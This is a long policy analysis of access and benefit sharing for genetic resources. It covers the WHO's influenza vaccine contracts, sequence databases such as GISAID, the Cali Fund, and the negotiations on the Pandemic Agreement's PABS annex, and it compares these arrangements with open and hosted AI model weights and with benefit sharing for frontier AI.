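The signed contracts differ in the amount of vaccine, how disputes are settled and how legal costs are divided. One contract with the Japanese manufacturer Denka Seiken requires arbitration in Geneva under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Others begin with conciliation, in which a neutral person helps the parties to settle but cannot impose a decision, and some of these provide no further step. Some contracts make the WHO responsible for costs that its employees cause through gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

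Strobeyko draws on this experience to advise the governments negotiating a similar system for other pathogens. He would set the clauses on disputes, liability and force majeure in advance, and would not let a pandemic excuse non-delivery. He would also eliminate or strictly limit confidential terms. He would still let recipients choose which benefits to provide from a menu, because a vaccine manufacturer, a syringe maker and a university have different things to offer.

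This division seems sensible because the choice between donating vaccine and licensing technology depends on what a company can do, while there is no obvious reason for the definition of force majeure to vary between companies. However, stricter terms might deter some companies from signing, and they would not bind a government that imposed an export ban.

Strobeyko also thinks it unrealistic to expect the WHO to take wealthy companies to arbitration regularly. He suggests that it first try conciliation and measures within the system, such as suspending a company's access, and keep formal proceedings for bad faith or major breaches. Suspension works best against companies that need new samples every year, as influenza vaccine makers do, and has little effect on a company that needs only one.

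The provider of an AI model keeps the same continuing control if it hosts the model, but loses it if it hands over the weights. If a developer promised to reserve computing capacity for poorer countries in an emergency, that promise would face the same test as the vaccine promises, because the developer's paying customers and its own government would probably want the capacity at the same time.

The influenza contracts also offer limited protection against dangerous users, even though they cover pathogens. They require safe handling, which reduces the risk of accidents, and the tracking system gives the WHO a record of who has which virus. But the model SMTA 2, like the plant treaty's contract, has no procedure for checking whether a recipient can be trusted, and SMTA 1 leaves biosecurity to each country's rules.

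## What happens when the shared resource is copyable data?

Contracts for seeds and viruses lose much of their force once someone publishes the genetic sequence. Anyone can then download the sequence, make the molecule it describes and sell a product without signing anything. Negotiators call genetic sequence data and related information "digital sequence information" (DSI), though the term is loosely defined. The main public databases provide it free and without conditions, while GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to register and accept a contract. The Cali Fund, which opened in 2025, asks large companies for a share of their income regardless of which sequences they have used. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085.

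### From sample to file

A sequencing machine reads the order of the four chemical units of DNA, which scientists write as A, C, G and T. The gene for a typical enzyme runs to about a thousand letters and fits on one page. A company can get from that page to a product in a few steps:

1. A researcher collects a soil bacterium under a contract with the provider country, sequences it and posts the sequence in a public database, as many journals require.
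2. A company in another country downloads the sequence.
3. The company sends it to a DNA synthesis firm, which builds the gene from chemicals.
4. The company puts the gene into yeast, and the yeast makes the enzyme.

The company never handled the bacterium, so nobody had occasion to ask it to sign a contract. The researcher did sign one, but Lawson, Englezos and Rourke (2025), in *Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines*, point out that such a contract limits what its parties may do with the information and does not bind third parties. The provider country could forbid publication, but that would also keep the data from other scientists, and another laboratory might still find the same gene elsewhere.

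Strobeyko notes in *When science meets sovereignty* that the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Nagoya Protocol apply only to physical samples. Under the PIP Framework, a company's use of influenza sequences can count towards its annual contribution to the WHO, but the WHO relies on the company to report that use.

A growing number of countries have responded with national laws that claim control over sequence data. Strobeyko reviewed 14 of these laws and argues that control at the point of access suits this data badly because it crosses borders in bulk. Some European users of physical samples have reported that each negotiation cost between €500 and €10,000 and took up to three years. At those prices, a researcher comparing one gene across samples from 100 countries would spend between €50,000 and €1 million on negotiations before starting work.

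### Why tracing fails

Lawson and colleagues distinguish two ways of following a resource. "Track and trace" means following it forward from the source, as a courier tracks a parcel to a customer. "Traceability" means working backward from the product, as a carmaker does when it recalls a faulty vehicle. Both are feasible for a packet of seed because it is in one place at a time.

Sequences are much harder to track because researchers rarely use them one at a time. To improve an enzyme, for example, a biochemist may line up thousands of related sequences from different species. If a position has the same letter in all of them, it is probably essential, and if it varies, the biochemist can try changing it. The comparison needs a large collection, but removing any one sequence would probably not change the result, so no single source would be the obvious recipient of a royalty on the improved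 enzyme.

The country of origin is also ambiguous. Bacteria in Kenya and Peru may carry an identical gene, and a company could say it used whichever copy came with fewer obligations. Many older database records don't name a country.

In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity accepted that tracking and tracing all DSI "is not practical". They still wanted companies to pay for using it, so they needed a payment that did not depend on the history of each file.

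### Open databases

The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC) links the American database GenBank with its European and Japanese counterparts. The three exchange records, so a sequence that a laboratory sends to one appears in all three. Users don't have to register, pay or accept restrictions on what they do with the data.

This arrangement passes the access test better than any ABS regime. A student with an internet connection can search the same records as a drug company, though the student may have no laboratory in which to use the results. Software can compare a new virus with everything on file within minutes.

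The decision that created the Cali Fund in November 2024 gave public databases a modest role. Governments expect their operators to tell users about benefit sharing, make sure new entries record the country of origin, and require submitters to state that no restriction prevents sharing. They do not expect public databases, universities or public research institutes to pay. A company may learn from a website notice that it ought to contribute, but the notice does not create a contract.

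### GISAID's contract

GISAID, which scientists launched in 2008, grew out of the same bird flu dispute as the PIP Framework. Many laboratories were reluctant to use open databases because someone else could analyse their data and publish first. GISAID lets laboratories share sequences while keeping their rights over the data.

Access to GISAID's virus sequences is free, but users must identify themselves and accept a binding agreement. They must credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced each virus, and try to collaborate with them. They may not pass the sequences to anyone who hasn't accepted the same terms. This last rule resembles the chain of contracts in the plant treaty, except that GISAID ties it to a personal account.

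During the Covid-19 pandemic GISAID became the main place to share coronavirus genomes. Laboratories around the world contributed more than 15 million of them, many from countries that might have hesitated to use an open database. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa used it to alert the world to the Omicron variant. Other governments responded with travel bans on the region. GISAID's agreement gave the scientists credit for their work, but it did not entitle their countries to vaccines or money.

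Scientists have also complained about how GISAID uses its control over user accounts. In March 2023 an international group found genetic data from the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known Covid-19 patients had worked or shopped, that Chinese researchers had uploaded to GISAID. After the group posted its own analysis, GISAID temporarily suspended its members' access and accused them of breaking the agreement. The scientists replied that they had offered to collaborate with the Chinese team. The following month the journal *Science* published an investigation in which researchers described losing access without a clear explanation. The investigation also raised doubts about who governed the database.

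GISAID can enforce its terms without going to court because virus researchers constantly need new sequences and it can threaten to suspend their access. This dependence also leaves a researcher who believes a suspension is unfair with little choice but to satisfy GISAID, and other researchers may avoid criticising GISAID. An independent appeals process would reduce this problem without weakening the contract.

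In 2025 the WHO published principles for platforms that share pathogen genomes. Strobeyko wants databases to follow these principles and to remain compatible with each other. He would leave access to sequences largely open and attach duties to later events, such as a publication, a patent or the sale of a product. Governments negotiating the wider pathogen-sharing system disagree about whether databases should allow anonymous users.

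### How the Cali Fund calculates a payment

The Cali Fund applies to companies in industries that benefit, directly or indirectly, from digital sequence information (DSI). The listed industries include drugs, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and information and technical services related to DSI, including AI.

Only larger companies are expected to pay. A company qualifies if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The fund then asks for 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10% of revenue, so a more profitable company would pay less on the revenue basis:

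| Company | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seed breeder: $100 million revenue, $6 million profit | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Drug maker: $50 billion revenue, $10 billion profit | $100 million | $50 million |
| Protein-design firm: $60 million revenue, $80 million in assets, no profit | $0 | $60,000 |

At least half of the money should go to needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify themselves. Much of the rest would support conservation in developing countries. A provider country doesn't have to prove that anyone used its sequences, so it avoids the investigation that the Nagoya Protocol requires.

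### Who has paid

The decision only invites companies to contribute, and the amounts are indicative, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted when governments adopted it. Governments can pass laws that require or encourage companies to pay, but Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that none had introduced incentives or was discussing them.

The fund's designers mentioned a possible $1 billion a year. At 0.1% of revenue, that would require contributions from companies with combined sales of $1 trillion. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, lists the contributors after 20 months. The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI gave $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian firm E-BIOM gave $1,085. Two others had pledged a total of $3,571. These sums are far smaller than even the Nagoya Protocol's $54 million.

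These sums suggest that the contributors were below the size at which companies are expected to pay. If Prozomix used the standard rates, its $5,000 would correspond to $5 million in revenue or $500,000 in profit, each a tenth of the threshold. No large drug, seed or cosmetics company appears on the list.

Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company has little reason to pay if its competitors don't. She also thought the small total alone was not enough to call the Cali Fund a failure. That is fair for a new institution, but lack of time is a weaker excuse for the fund than for the plant treaty, because a drug company could pay immediately from its existing sales.

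Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money, and assurance that countries will accept proof of payment instead of charging them again under national law. Guilherme Cintra of IFPMA, the drug industry's federation, said the mechanism overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that IFPMA also lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

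The worry about paying twice is reasonable, since the fund can't stop a country from applying its own ABS law. The complaint about how companies use data also has some merit, because a drug maker whose best-selling product was developed without DSI would still pay on its whole revenue. But a flat rate will be inexact in individual cases, and charging by actual use would again require tracing that use.

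### The decision in Yerevan

Governments took up these disputes at the biodiversity conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether companies should pay on their total income or could choose to count only products that use DSI. It also asked whether the fund should start issuing certificates and distributing money, or wait until governments had refined the rules.

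The conference president then proposed a compromise draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. It reaffirmed the rates of 1% and 0.1% and left the product-based option for further study. A new working group would develop the mechanism and report to the next conference, in Quito in 2028. Governments and others could also submit views on the meaning of "direct and indirect use" of DSI, which was still unsettled two years after the fund's creation.

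Under the draft, companies that pay could receive annual certificates on a trial basis. The certificates' legal effect was still under discussion, so they would not yet guarantee protection from being billed again. The draft also allowed the fund to pay out before 2028, but only if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

If the fund reached $150 million and distributed all of it, developing countries and countries with economies in transition would get $75 million. They would share 20% of that money equally, 10% according to income and 70% according to an index of their biodiversity. The other $75 million would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, with 90% of it reserved for those outside developed countries.

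Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts in Yerevan. The president's draft would leave contributions voluntary, so companies would face no penalty for not paying, though they would have somewhat more certainty about what they get if they do.

### Genetic resources from the high seas

The United Nations agreement on biodiversity in international waters, which entered into force in January 2026, covers physical samples and digital sequence information from organisms that belong to no single country. Researchers notify a central clearing-house before and after they collect material, and each batch receives an identifier. Lawson and colleagues explain that the identifiers are meant to link research results to the original collection, although the details of tracing remain unsettled. Benefit sharing can start before tracing works, because developed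 countries that join must pay into a fund every year, in proportion to their contributions to the agreement's budget. Members can later add other payments, including some tied to commercial products. Charging governments is less precise than charging the companies that profit, but a treaty can bind governments directly.

### Models trained on sequences

AI makes it even harder to connect a product with its genetic sources. A biological model can learn from sequences much as a language model learns from text, by predicting missing or following letters. The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025 and published its weights. They trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Such models can propose sequences that no organism is known to contain.

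Lawson and colleagues identify three points at which a developer or user of such a model might owe benefits. They are easiest to see in the case of a company that wants an enzyme to break down plastic:

- **Training.** Millions of sequences adjust the model's weights, but the finished enzyme has no recorded link to any of them.
- **Testing.** The developer uses other sequences to check the model's predictions. They may affect whether the company trusts the model without appearing in the enzyme at all.
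- **Use.** The company gives the model a particular sequence, perhaps from an Ethiopian microbe, and asks it for a better version.

The Ethiopian sequence is the easiest to identify, because the company chose it. If every sequence in the training data had an owner, the developer would need so many agreements that the model might never be built, a problem Lawson and colleagues call a "tragedy of the anti-commons". In practice, most of the data is already in the public domain, so there is no owner to negotiate with.

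They suggest that explainable AI, meaning models whose workings people can follow, might solve part of the problem by showing which data mattered. They doubt it would help much, since most current models can't be explained. Even a perfect explanation might have little practical use. If 10 million sequences contributed equally to a product that earned $1 million in royalties, each would be due 10 cents.

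The ETC Group, which campaigns on the social effects of new technologies, sees the problem as one of power as well as accounting. In *Black Box Biotechnology* (2024), it and two allied organisations warned that companies using AI to design proteins and other biological parts ("generative biology") could draw on genetic data from the global South and own the results without sharing the benefits. An opaque model makes this easier, because a community can't show that its plants or microbes influenced the design.

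The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, said in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the Cali Fund's mechanism must not become another way to digitise and sell the South's genetic resources without consent. A payment from a company does not answer this objection, because communities that did not want anyone to use their resources would receive money but would still have had no say.

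The Cali Fund's sector list covers specialised biology AI companies, and TierraViva AI was among the first to pay. The position of general-purpose developers is less clear. A developer with $20 billion in revenue, including $100 million from biology tools, would owe $20 million at 0.1% of total revenue, or $100,000 under the product-based option. If it made no profit and chose the profit-based option, it would owe nothing.

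### Sequences and weights

Publishing a model's weights puts the owner in much the same position as a country whose sequences are in GenBank. A contract binds only the people who sign it, and anyone who gets the file from a third party may have signed nothing. Copyright can bind people who never signed, but it may not protect weights, because a training process, not a human author, sets the numbers.

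Each way of sharing sequences has a rough equivalent for open-weight models. Unconditional downloads resemble the INSDC's approach. Some developers already ask people to identify themselves and accept terms before they download a model, which is closer to GISAID's approach. This gives the developer a record of the first recipients, but suspending access would be a weaker threat than at GISAID, because someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it for years.

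A levy on large AI companies, modelled on the Cali Fund, would not require establishing which model contributed to which product. The fund's first 20 months suggest that such a levy would have to be compulsory. It would also do nothing for safety, because companies would pay only after earning money, and by then someone else, who is unlikely to pay the levy, may have used the same public file to cause harm.

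Leaving dangerous material out is the more reliable safeguard for published files. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. A skilled user with the weights can still train the model further on the excluded viruses.

Model weights differ from genetic sequences when the owner doesn't publish them. A laboratory that wants to make a gene has to know its sequence, so using the information means having a copy. A hospital can use a hosted AI model without having the weights, so the owner can require a contract before giving access, although distillation weakens this control. Provider countries have no such arrangement for sequences. They also can't prevent another country from sequencing the same virus once it has crossed a border, whereas a competitor that wants an equivalent frontier model has to build one.

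## Why is the wider pathogen-sharing system still not agreed?

Governments disagree about whether anyone should be able to get dangerous viruses, or their genetic sequences, without first promising something in return. Most developing countries want every user to accept terms before getting access. The European Union and several other rich countries want some sharing to continue without conditions. Until governments settle this, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, can't open for signature. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and are now aiming for May 2027.

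### What Article 12 promises

Article 12 of the Agreement establishes the pathogen access and benefit-sharing system (PABS). It would extend the kind of bargain in the PIP Framework from influenza to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and it covers sequence data as well as samples. The text that the WHO put to its member governments places countries' rapid sharing of samples and data "on an equal footing" with users' sharing of the benefits.

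The firmest promise applies once the WHO has declared a pandemic emergency. Each participating manufacturer must then give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, as it makes them. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the share at affordable prices. These shares match the PIP Framework's standard rates. The reserved portion is less certain, because 20% is a target and the article allows "flexibility" for each manufacturer's nature and capacity. The donation has no such qualification, which makes it stricter than the 8% that many influenza contracts accepted.

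Article 12 leaves the rest to an annex. The article doesn't define "participating manufacturer", so a company might escape the 20% by not participating. For health emergencies short of a pandemic, it requires the annex to include benefits but leaves their content open. It also calls for both "traceability measures and open access to data" without explaining how to combine them. One clause requires all parts of the system to start at the same time, so that no country has to hand over virus samples while the benefits are still under negotiation.

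### From May 2026 to May 2027

Governments had expected to adopt the annex at the May 2026 World Health Assembly. The Agreement would then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, warned that ratification alone could take years.

The working group on the annex began in July 2025 and didn't finish in time, so on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave it another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, points out that the new mandate expressly includes developing "legally binding contracts". This makes it harder for any government to argue that companies should share benefits only voluntarily. The Assembly also allowed for a special session as early as the end of 2026,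 but by July 2026 negotiators considered one unlikely.

The group met again from 2 to 13 November. Its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, and his French colleague Anne-Claire Amprou praised the constructive mood. But chairs have good reason to sound hopeful, and News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds have produced no agreement. Three more rounds are due, in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments again committed to the May 2027 deadline.

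### Must every user register?

The Africa Group wants users to identify themselves and accept terms before they see any data. So does the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 countries that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. With a few allies, the two groups represent more than 80 countries and about three-quarters of the world's people.

Their main reason is that the WHO can't ask a company to share its vaccine if it doesn't know that the company used the data. Viviana Munoz Tellez and Nirmalya Syam of the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, give another example in an April 2026 policy brief. A researcher may download a sequence for a scientific paper and later use it in a commercial product. Without registration, the system depends on the researcher to report the change. Registration would also create a record of who has obtained the genomes of dangerous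 viruses.

The EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland oppose compulsory registration and have questioned whether it is technically feasible, according to *WHO*, a report for Third World Network (Ramakrishnan and Shashikant, 2026). In July, governments asked representatives of the databases whether it was feasible. Those from the public INSDC databases complained that governments wanted them to police their users. Representatives of every database except GISAID suggested using AI to search patents, regulatory filings and publications for the identifiers of particular sequences, but conceded that this would be difficult. Some delegates from developing countries concluded that the obstacle was political.

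Third World Network, which campaigns on the developing countries' side, relied on anonymous delegates for much of this account. But GISAID grew large while requiring registration, which supports those countries' view that such a requirement is feasible.

A better objection is that the conditions would restrict what scientists can do with the data. Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit group that works on access to medicines, wants researchers to be able to combine pathogen data with other data across many databases and tools. Under the developing countries' proposals, a researcher could pass a sequence only to other registered users. That would stop the researcher from publishing the full dataset behind a study, even though other scientists may need it to check the findings.

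Not all scientists favour open access. *Open access or open extraction?*, a promoted article by the Brazilian and Namibian scientists de Lima Campos and Sylvester, begins with the nurse who collected a Covid-19 sample in Brazil's public health system and the public laboratory that processed it. Taxpayers in the provider country paid for that work, and an anonymous download gives them nothing directly in return.

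### Fixed contracts or separate negotiations?

In December 2025 the developing countries proposed three standard contracts: one for laboratories in a WHO network, one for outside recipients such as vaccine makers, and one for users of sequence data. Under the drafts, companies would pay up to 1.5% of their gross revenue from each product every year. On a vaccine with sales of $10 billion, that could come to $150 million, more than four times what all influenza companies together paid the WHO in 2025. The drafts would also ban intellectual property claims on the samples, the sequences and anything users develop from them.

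The EU and other industrialised countries prefer an annex that sets minimum requirements, after which the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer. They argue that requiring a full contract at the earliest stage of research would slow the work and burden small companies, even if no product followed. Buder reports that they also worry companies and scientists would bypass the system. In July the EU also said that the proposed contracts were out of date and overlapped with the annex.

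The PIP Framework's record supports fixing at least the legal clauses in advance, because separate negotiations produced confidential terms and possible excuses for not delivering vaccine. The record is less helpful on the ban on intellectual property. A company that couldn't patent its vaccine might decline to sign, and the South Centre paper acknowledges that the ban remains contested. It suggests letting companies keep their patents but license them free of charge to the WHO, which could pass the licences on to manufacturers in developing countries.

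A strict contract has no effect on companies that refuse to sign it. In an early submission, the EU described the manufacturers' contracts as "both legally-binding and voluntarily concluded", so a company would be bound only if it chose to sign. Countries, however, would have to share their viruses from the start. The South Centre paper therefore proposes that this duty begin only after a minimum number of manufacturers have signed. An earlier draft of the annex included such a threshold in brackets, which mark text that governments haven't agreed on. The officials running the talks left it out of their March 2026 draft.

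In a later text, the EU also proposed an incentive for manufacturers to sign contracts with the WHO. A manufacturer that signed would be exempt from other international ABS rules for the products covered by the contract. This would address the fear of paying twice that companies have raised about the Cali Fund. A law firm writing on LexBlog still expects the system to raise "difficult financial, legal and operational questions" for companies, which would have to set aside a fifth of their output in an emergency.

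### Benefits before a pandemic

The WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern long before a disease becomes a pandemic. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, for example, was such an emergency but never a pandemic. If the 20% applied only in pandemics, a country could share an Ebola virus and have no claim on the resulting vaccine.

Developing countries want manufacturers to reserve 20% of production in these lesser emergencies too, and to supply it without profit. The South Centre paper argues that early supply matters most, because rich governments haven't yet bought up the available doses. Early vaccination might also stop the disease from spreading further. EU proposals have been narrower. One draft limits the 20% to the time "while the declaration of pandemic emergency remains in effect". It would make donated products available "ex-factory", which would leave the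 WHO to arrange transport.

The same dispute affects the list of pathogens that countries must share. According to a delegate cited by Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO*, some developed countries at the September meeting wanted the list to include pathogens that could cause a lesser emergency, but wouldn't commit to providing benefits during one. Other governments, rich and poor, suggested starting with a short list.

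Many governments, especially in developed countries, also want a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worries that a government might otherwise say nothing about a dangerous virus because nobody had yet fallen ill. Other countries want to assess the risk before they report, because their scientists may find a new virus in remote wildlife that poses no immediate risk to people. Both concerns are reasonable, but each government's willingness to accept a short deadline also depends on what it will get in return for sharing.

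### The federated and hybrid models

In July 2026 both sides presented complete designs. South Africa presented the Africa Group's federated model, and Spain presented the hybrid model favoured by the EU. Both models use a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, WHO-recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. Both also attach a permanent identifier to each sample and to the sequences obtained from it. The identifier shows where the material came from but doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

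Suppose that a laboratory in Ghana finds a new coronavirus. The two models would handle it as follows:

| Step | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the sample | The recipient accepts a standard contract before shipment | The recipient accepts a binding shipping agreement |
| Storing the sequence | Ghana keeps it in a database of its choice, ideally a national one | Ghana uses any database that the WHO recognises, including public ones |
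| Seeing the sequence | Only registered users, who can download the raw data only if Ghana permits it | Anyone, if Ghana chooses an open database; otherwise registered users |
| Owing benefits | Users accept the terms when they register, and manufacturers sign a WHO contract before access | Users commit themselves before access, promise to sign a contract later, or owe nothing, depending on the route |

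Under the federated model, a user would register once with a central WHO hub and receive a single credential. The hub would pass each request to the country or regional centre that holds the data, which could add its own terms. Researchers would then run their analysis in a secure workspace and take away the results. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the Africa Group's summary of the principle: "Access is granted, the resource is not." This arrangement resembles hosted access to an AI model. Manufacturers would donate 10% of their products and supply another 10% at cost, which is stricter than Article 12's "affordable prices".

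The Africa Group wants provider countries to keep control and do more of the science. In *WHO*, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) report that an African delegate told them the present system favours countries that already have laboratories and computing capacity. The Group therefore asks for money and technical help to build them in countries that lack them. Without that support, a national database might formally exist but fail when an outbreak began.

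The EU and others object that a centralised system could slow access. The Africa Group answers that a European genomic data project spanning 22 countries responds to queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That would be acceptable for a single query, but scientists tracking an outbreak repeatedly compare each new genome with thousands of others. If one country's computers were down, its virus genomes would be missing from the comparison. The European project handles human genomes, which need strict controls to protect patients' privacy.

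The hybrid model starts from the fact that scientists already share pathogen data in several ways. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, who supports the model, notes that they used a range of platforms during recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. She thinks a hybrid could attract more participants and so produce more benefits, provided that the duties to share those benefits are enforceable.

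A country could choose among three routes, which the EU presented as traffic lights. On the green route, users owe no benefits. On the orange route, they promise to sign a WHO contract later, and on the red route they must sign before they get anything. The orange route resembles the EU's emergency exception under the Nagoya Protocol. But Shashikant and Ramakrishnan object that the orange route has no deadline and no stated consequence for a company that never signs.

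### The objection to two routes

Munoz Tellez and Syam rejected an informal version of the hybrid model in April, before the model's formal presentation. They argue that the free route would soon become the normal one. If Ghana insisted on a contract and a neighbouring country shared a similar variant freely, a vaccine company would have a strong incentive to use the neighbour's. Ghana would then earn nothing. Its variants might also be missing from the data companies use to design vaccines, which could leave its population with a less suitable vaccine.

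A country's choice of route might also be less free than it looks. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), in another April report (*WHO*), quote a developing-country delegate who expected funders and research partners to press for the unconditional route. A laboratory that depends on a foreign grant would find it hard to refuse. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan also predict administrative chaos if about 100 countries each set their own conditions for samples and for data. Canada, a developed country, reportedly shared some of this concern.

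The prediction about companies is convincing, but it also poses a problem for a system with only one route. Munoz Tellez and Syam accept that a country may share its viruses openly outside PABS. The United States, which they treat as a likely non-party to the Agreement, has proposed separate deals with African countries for access to specimens. A company could therefore avoid the contract even if governments removed the green route from the annex. The federated model can't prevent this either, because once the coronavirus had spread from Ghana to another country, scientists there could sequence it and publish the result.

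### Duties when products are sold

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a September briefing note (Love, 2026), that governments are wrong to tie benefits to virus access. Access gives little leverage, he says, because companies can get the virus or its sequence elsewhere. Restricting access therefore slows scientific work without reliably producing vaccine for anyone. Proving that a company used a particular sequence may also be impractical.

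He would impose the duty when a company seeks authorisation for a product or sells it. Under the text that his organisation proposed in Knowledge Ecology International's *IGWG 7* (2026), each member government would do the following:

1. It would require a manufacturer that wanted to register or sell a pandemic product to show a binding agreement with the WHO.
2. That agreement would contain the production shares in Article 12.
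3. The duty would apply whether or not the manufacturer had used anything from PABS.

A vaccine maker could no longer avoid sharing benefits by downloading the sequence from an open database or buying a sample from a non-member country. The regulator would only need to check for a signed agreement, and scientists could share data freely. The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell AI services.

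How well Love's approach works depends on which governments join. If the United States stayed outside the Agreement, a company could sell there without signing anything. A company might also give up the markets of small member countries rather than sign. The rule would have much more force if a large group such as the EU joined.

Timing is another difficulty. The proposed duty applies only to products for the specific pathogen that countries are sharing, so a company might not face it until its new vaccine was ready. A government would then have to choose between enforcing the duty and vaccinating its own people. Knowing this, some companies might wait for an exemption. Governments could reduce the problem by getting likely manufacturers to sign before an emergency.

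Developing countries have the more basic objection that once they promise to share viruses unconditionally, they have nothing left to withhold. Their benefits would then depend on whether governments with large markets enforced the rule against companies, including domestic ones. During Covid-19, virus samples and sequences circulated quickly, but Caribbean countries were among the last to get vaccines. They have told the other negotiators that voluntary measures won't help them.

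At the November meeting, Pakistan responded to the argument that companies can get sequences elsewhere. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports Pakistan's view that availability somewhere is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". Speed matters because the first samples from an outbreak may exist in only one country, and a few weeks' delay at that point could cost many lives. That country therefore has some leverage for a short time, even if the virus soon becomes available elsewhere.

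Under Love's approach, countries could still bargain before joining by refusing to ratify the Agreement until enough governments with large markets had adopted the sales rule. That would move the dispute from the start of an outbreak to a time when delay is less dangerous. But countries would also give up the threat that Indonesia used in 2006, and those that had already joined would have little recourse if other governments later stopped enforcing the rule.

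The two positions overlap on the role of governments. The South Centre paper also calls for governments to ensure that commercial users under their jurisdiction accept the terms, and to enforce them. Governments could combine registration for access with a check at the point of sale, which would catch companies that had obtained the virus elsewhere. But rich countries would then have to impose binding duties on their own manufacturers, and the EU has so far described the contracts as voluntary.

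## Who would owe what to whom over AI models?

If governments copied access and benefit sharing for frontier models, a few American and Chinese companies would be the providers. Most countries seeking access would have little to offer that those companies couldn't get elsewhere. Poorer countries have a better argument based on fairness, but it supports giving them a share of AI's benefits, which need not include access to the most capable models.

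### The reversed bargain

An ordinary ABS deal works because the provider country has the plant or microbe and the foreign company has the laboratory and the customers. With a frontier model, one company holds the weights, employs the engineers, controls the computing power and has the customers. A health ministry that wants to use the model has nothing to bargain with comparable to the bird flu viruses that Indonesia could withhold.

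Payments could also go from poorer users to richer providers. Access and benefit sharing makes the user pay, partly because the user is usually richer. Under the same rule, a Kenyan clinic that built a diagnostic service on an American model would owe the American company part of its income. The plant treaty avoids this problem by sending users' payments to developing countries, but its gene banks are publicly funded and can do without the income, while an AI company has investors who expect a return.

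### What countries could offer

Developers need data to train models, but they have already collected vast amounts of public text. A country cannot withhold what its citizens have already posted online, just as it cannot withdraw a gene sequence from GenBank. Unpublished data gives it more to bargain with. A health ministry might have millions of X-rays with diagnoses, and a national broadcaster might have decades of recordings in a language with little text online. Hospitals in many countries could supply the X-rays, but only speakers of the language can supply the recordings. Even so, a company may not pay much for the recordings if those speakers are few or poor. The country also loses its leverage once it hands over the data, because the developer can keep using what the model has learned.

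A country with a large market has more leverage because companies would find it harder to replace. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could demand both access to frontier capabilities and help to develop its own. The paper describes India as the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest for OpenAI. To use this leverage, however, India would have to be willing to block services its own people and businesses rely on. The same threat from a country of five million would have little effect unless it acted with its neighbours.

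Small countries have some influence because the United States and China compete for customers and allies. Dennis and colleagues note that either power might share AI in return for diplomatic support or to help its companies win new markets. But nearly every country can offer political support, which makes it less valuable in bargaining. Wiaterek and Snoeij also warn that the rivalry pressures countries to choose a side.

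Energy may be worth more. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* examines the options of countries that have some power but can't match the two leaders. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main constraint on AI by 2030, even in the United States. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy needed to cool data centres. Chatham House thinks energy may give such countries their greatest leverage. A government could ask for part of a data centre's computing capacity in return for letting a developer build it. Several countries can make similar offers, though, so a developer can compare terms. The poorest countries, many of which lack reliable electricity, have little to offer here.

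Minerals give some poorer countries another source of bargaining power. IIED's *Producer countries and critical minerals diplomacy* cites Indonesia's measures to have nickel refined at home and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's controls on cobalt exports. Those policies concerned the metals trade, but they show that poorer producers can set terms. But a country that mines ore may still depend on another to process it. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, China has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, which chips and data centres need.

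Countries could also offer to support safety rules, though the value of that support depends on what each country could otherwise do. The United States needed Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to help enforce its limits on chip exports to China because they have essential parts of the supply chain that no other country could quickly replace. A country without large data centres gives up very little by promising not to train a frontier model, but it can still arrest people who launch cyberattacks from its territory, which no foreign government can lawfully do on its behalf.

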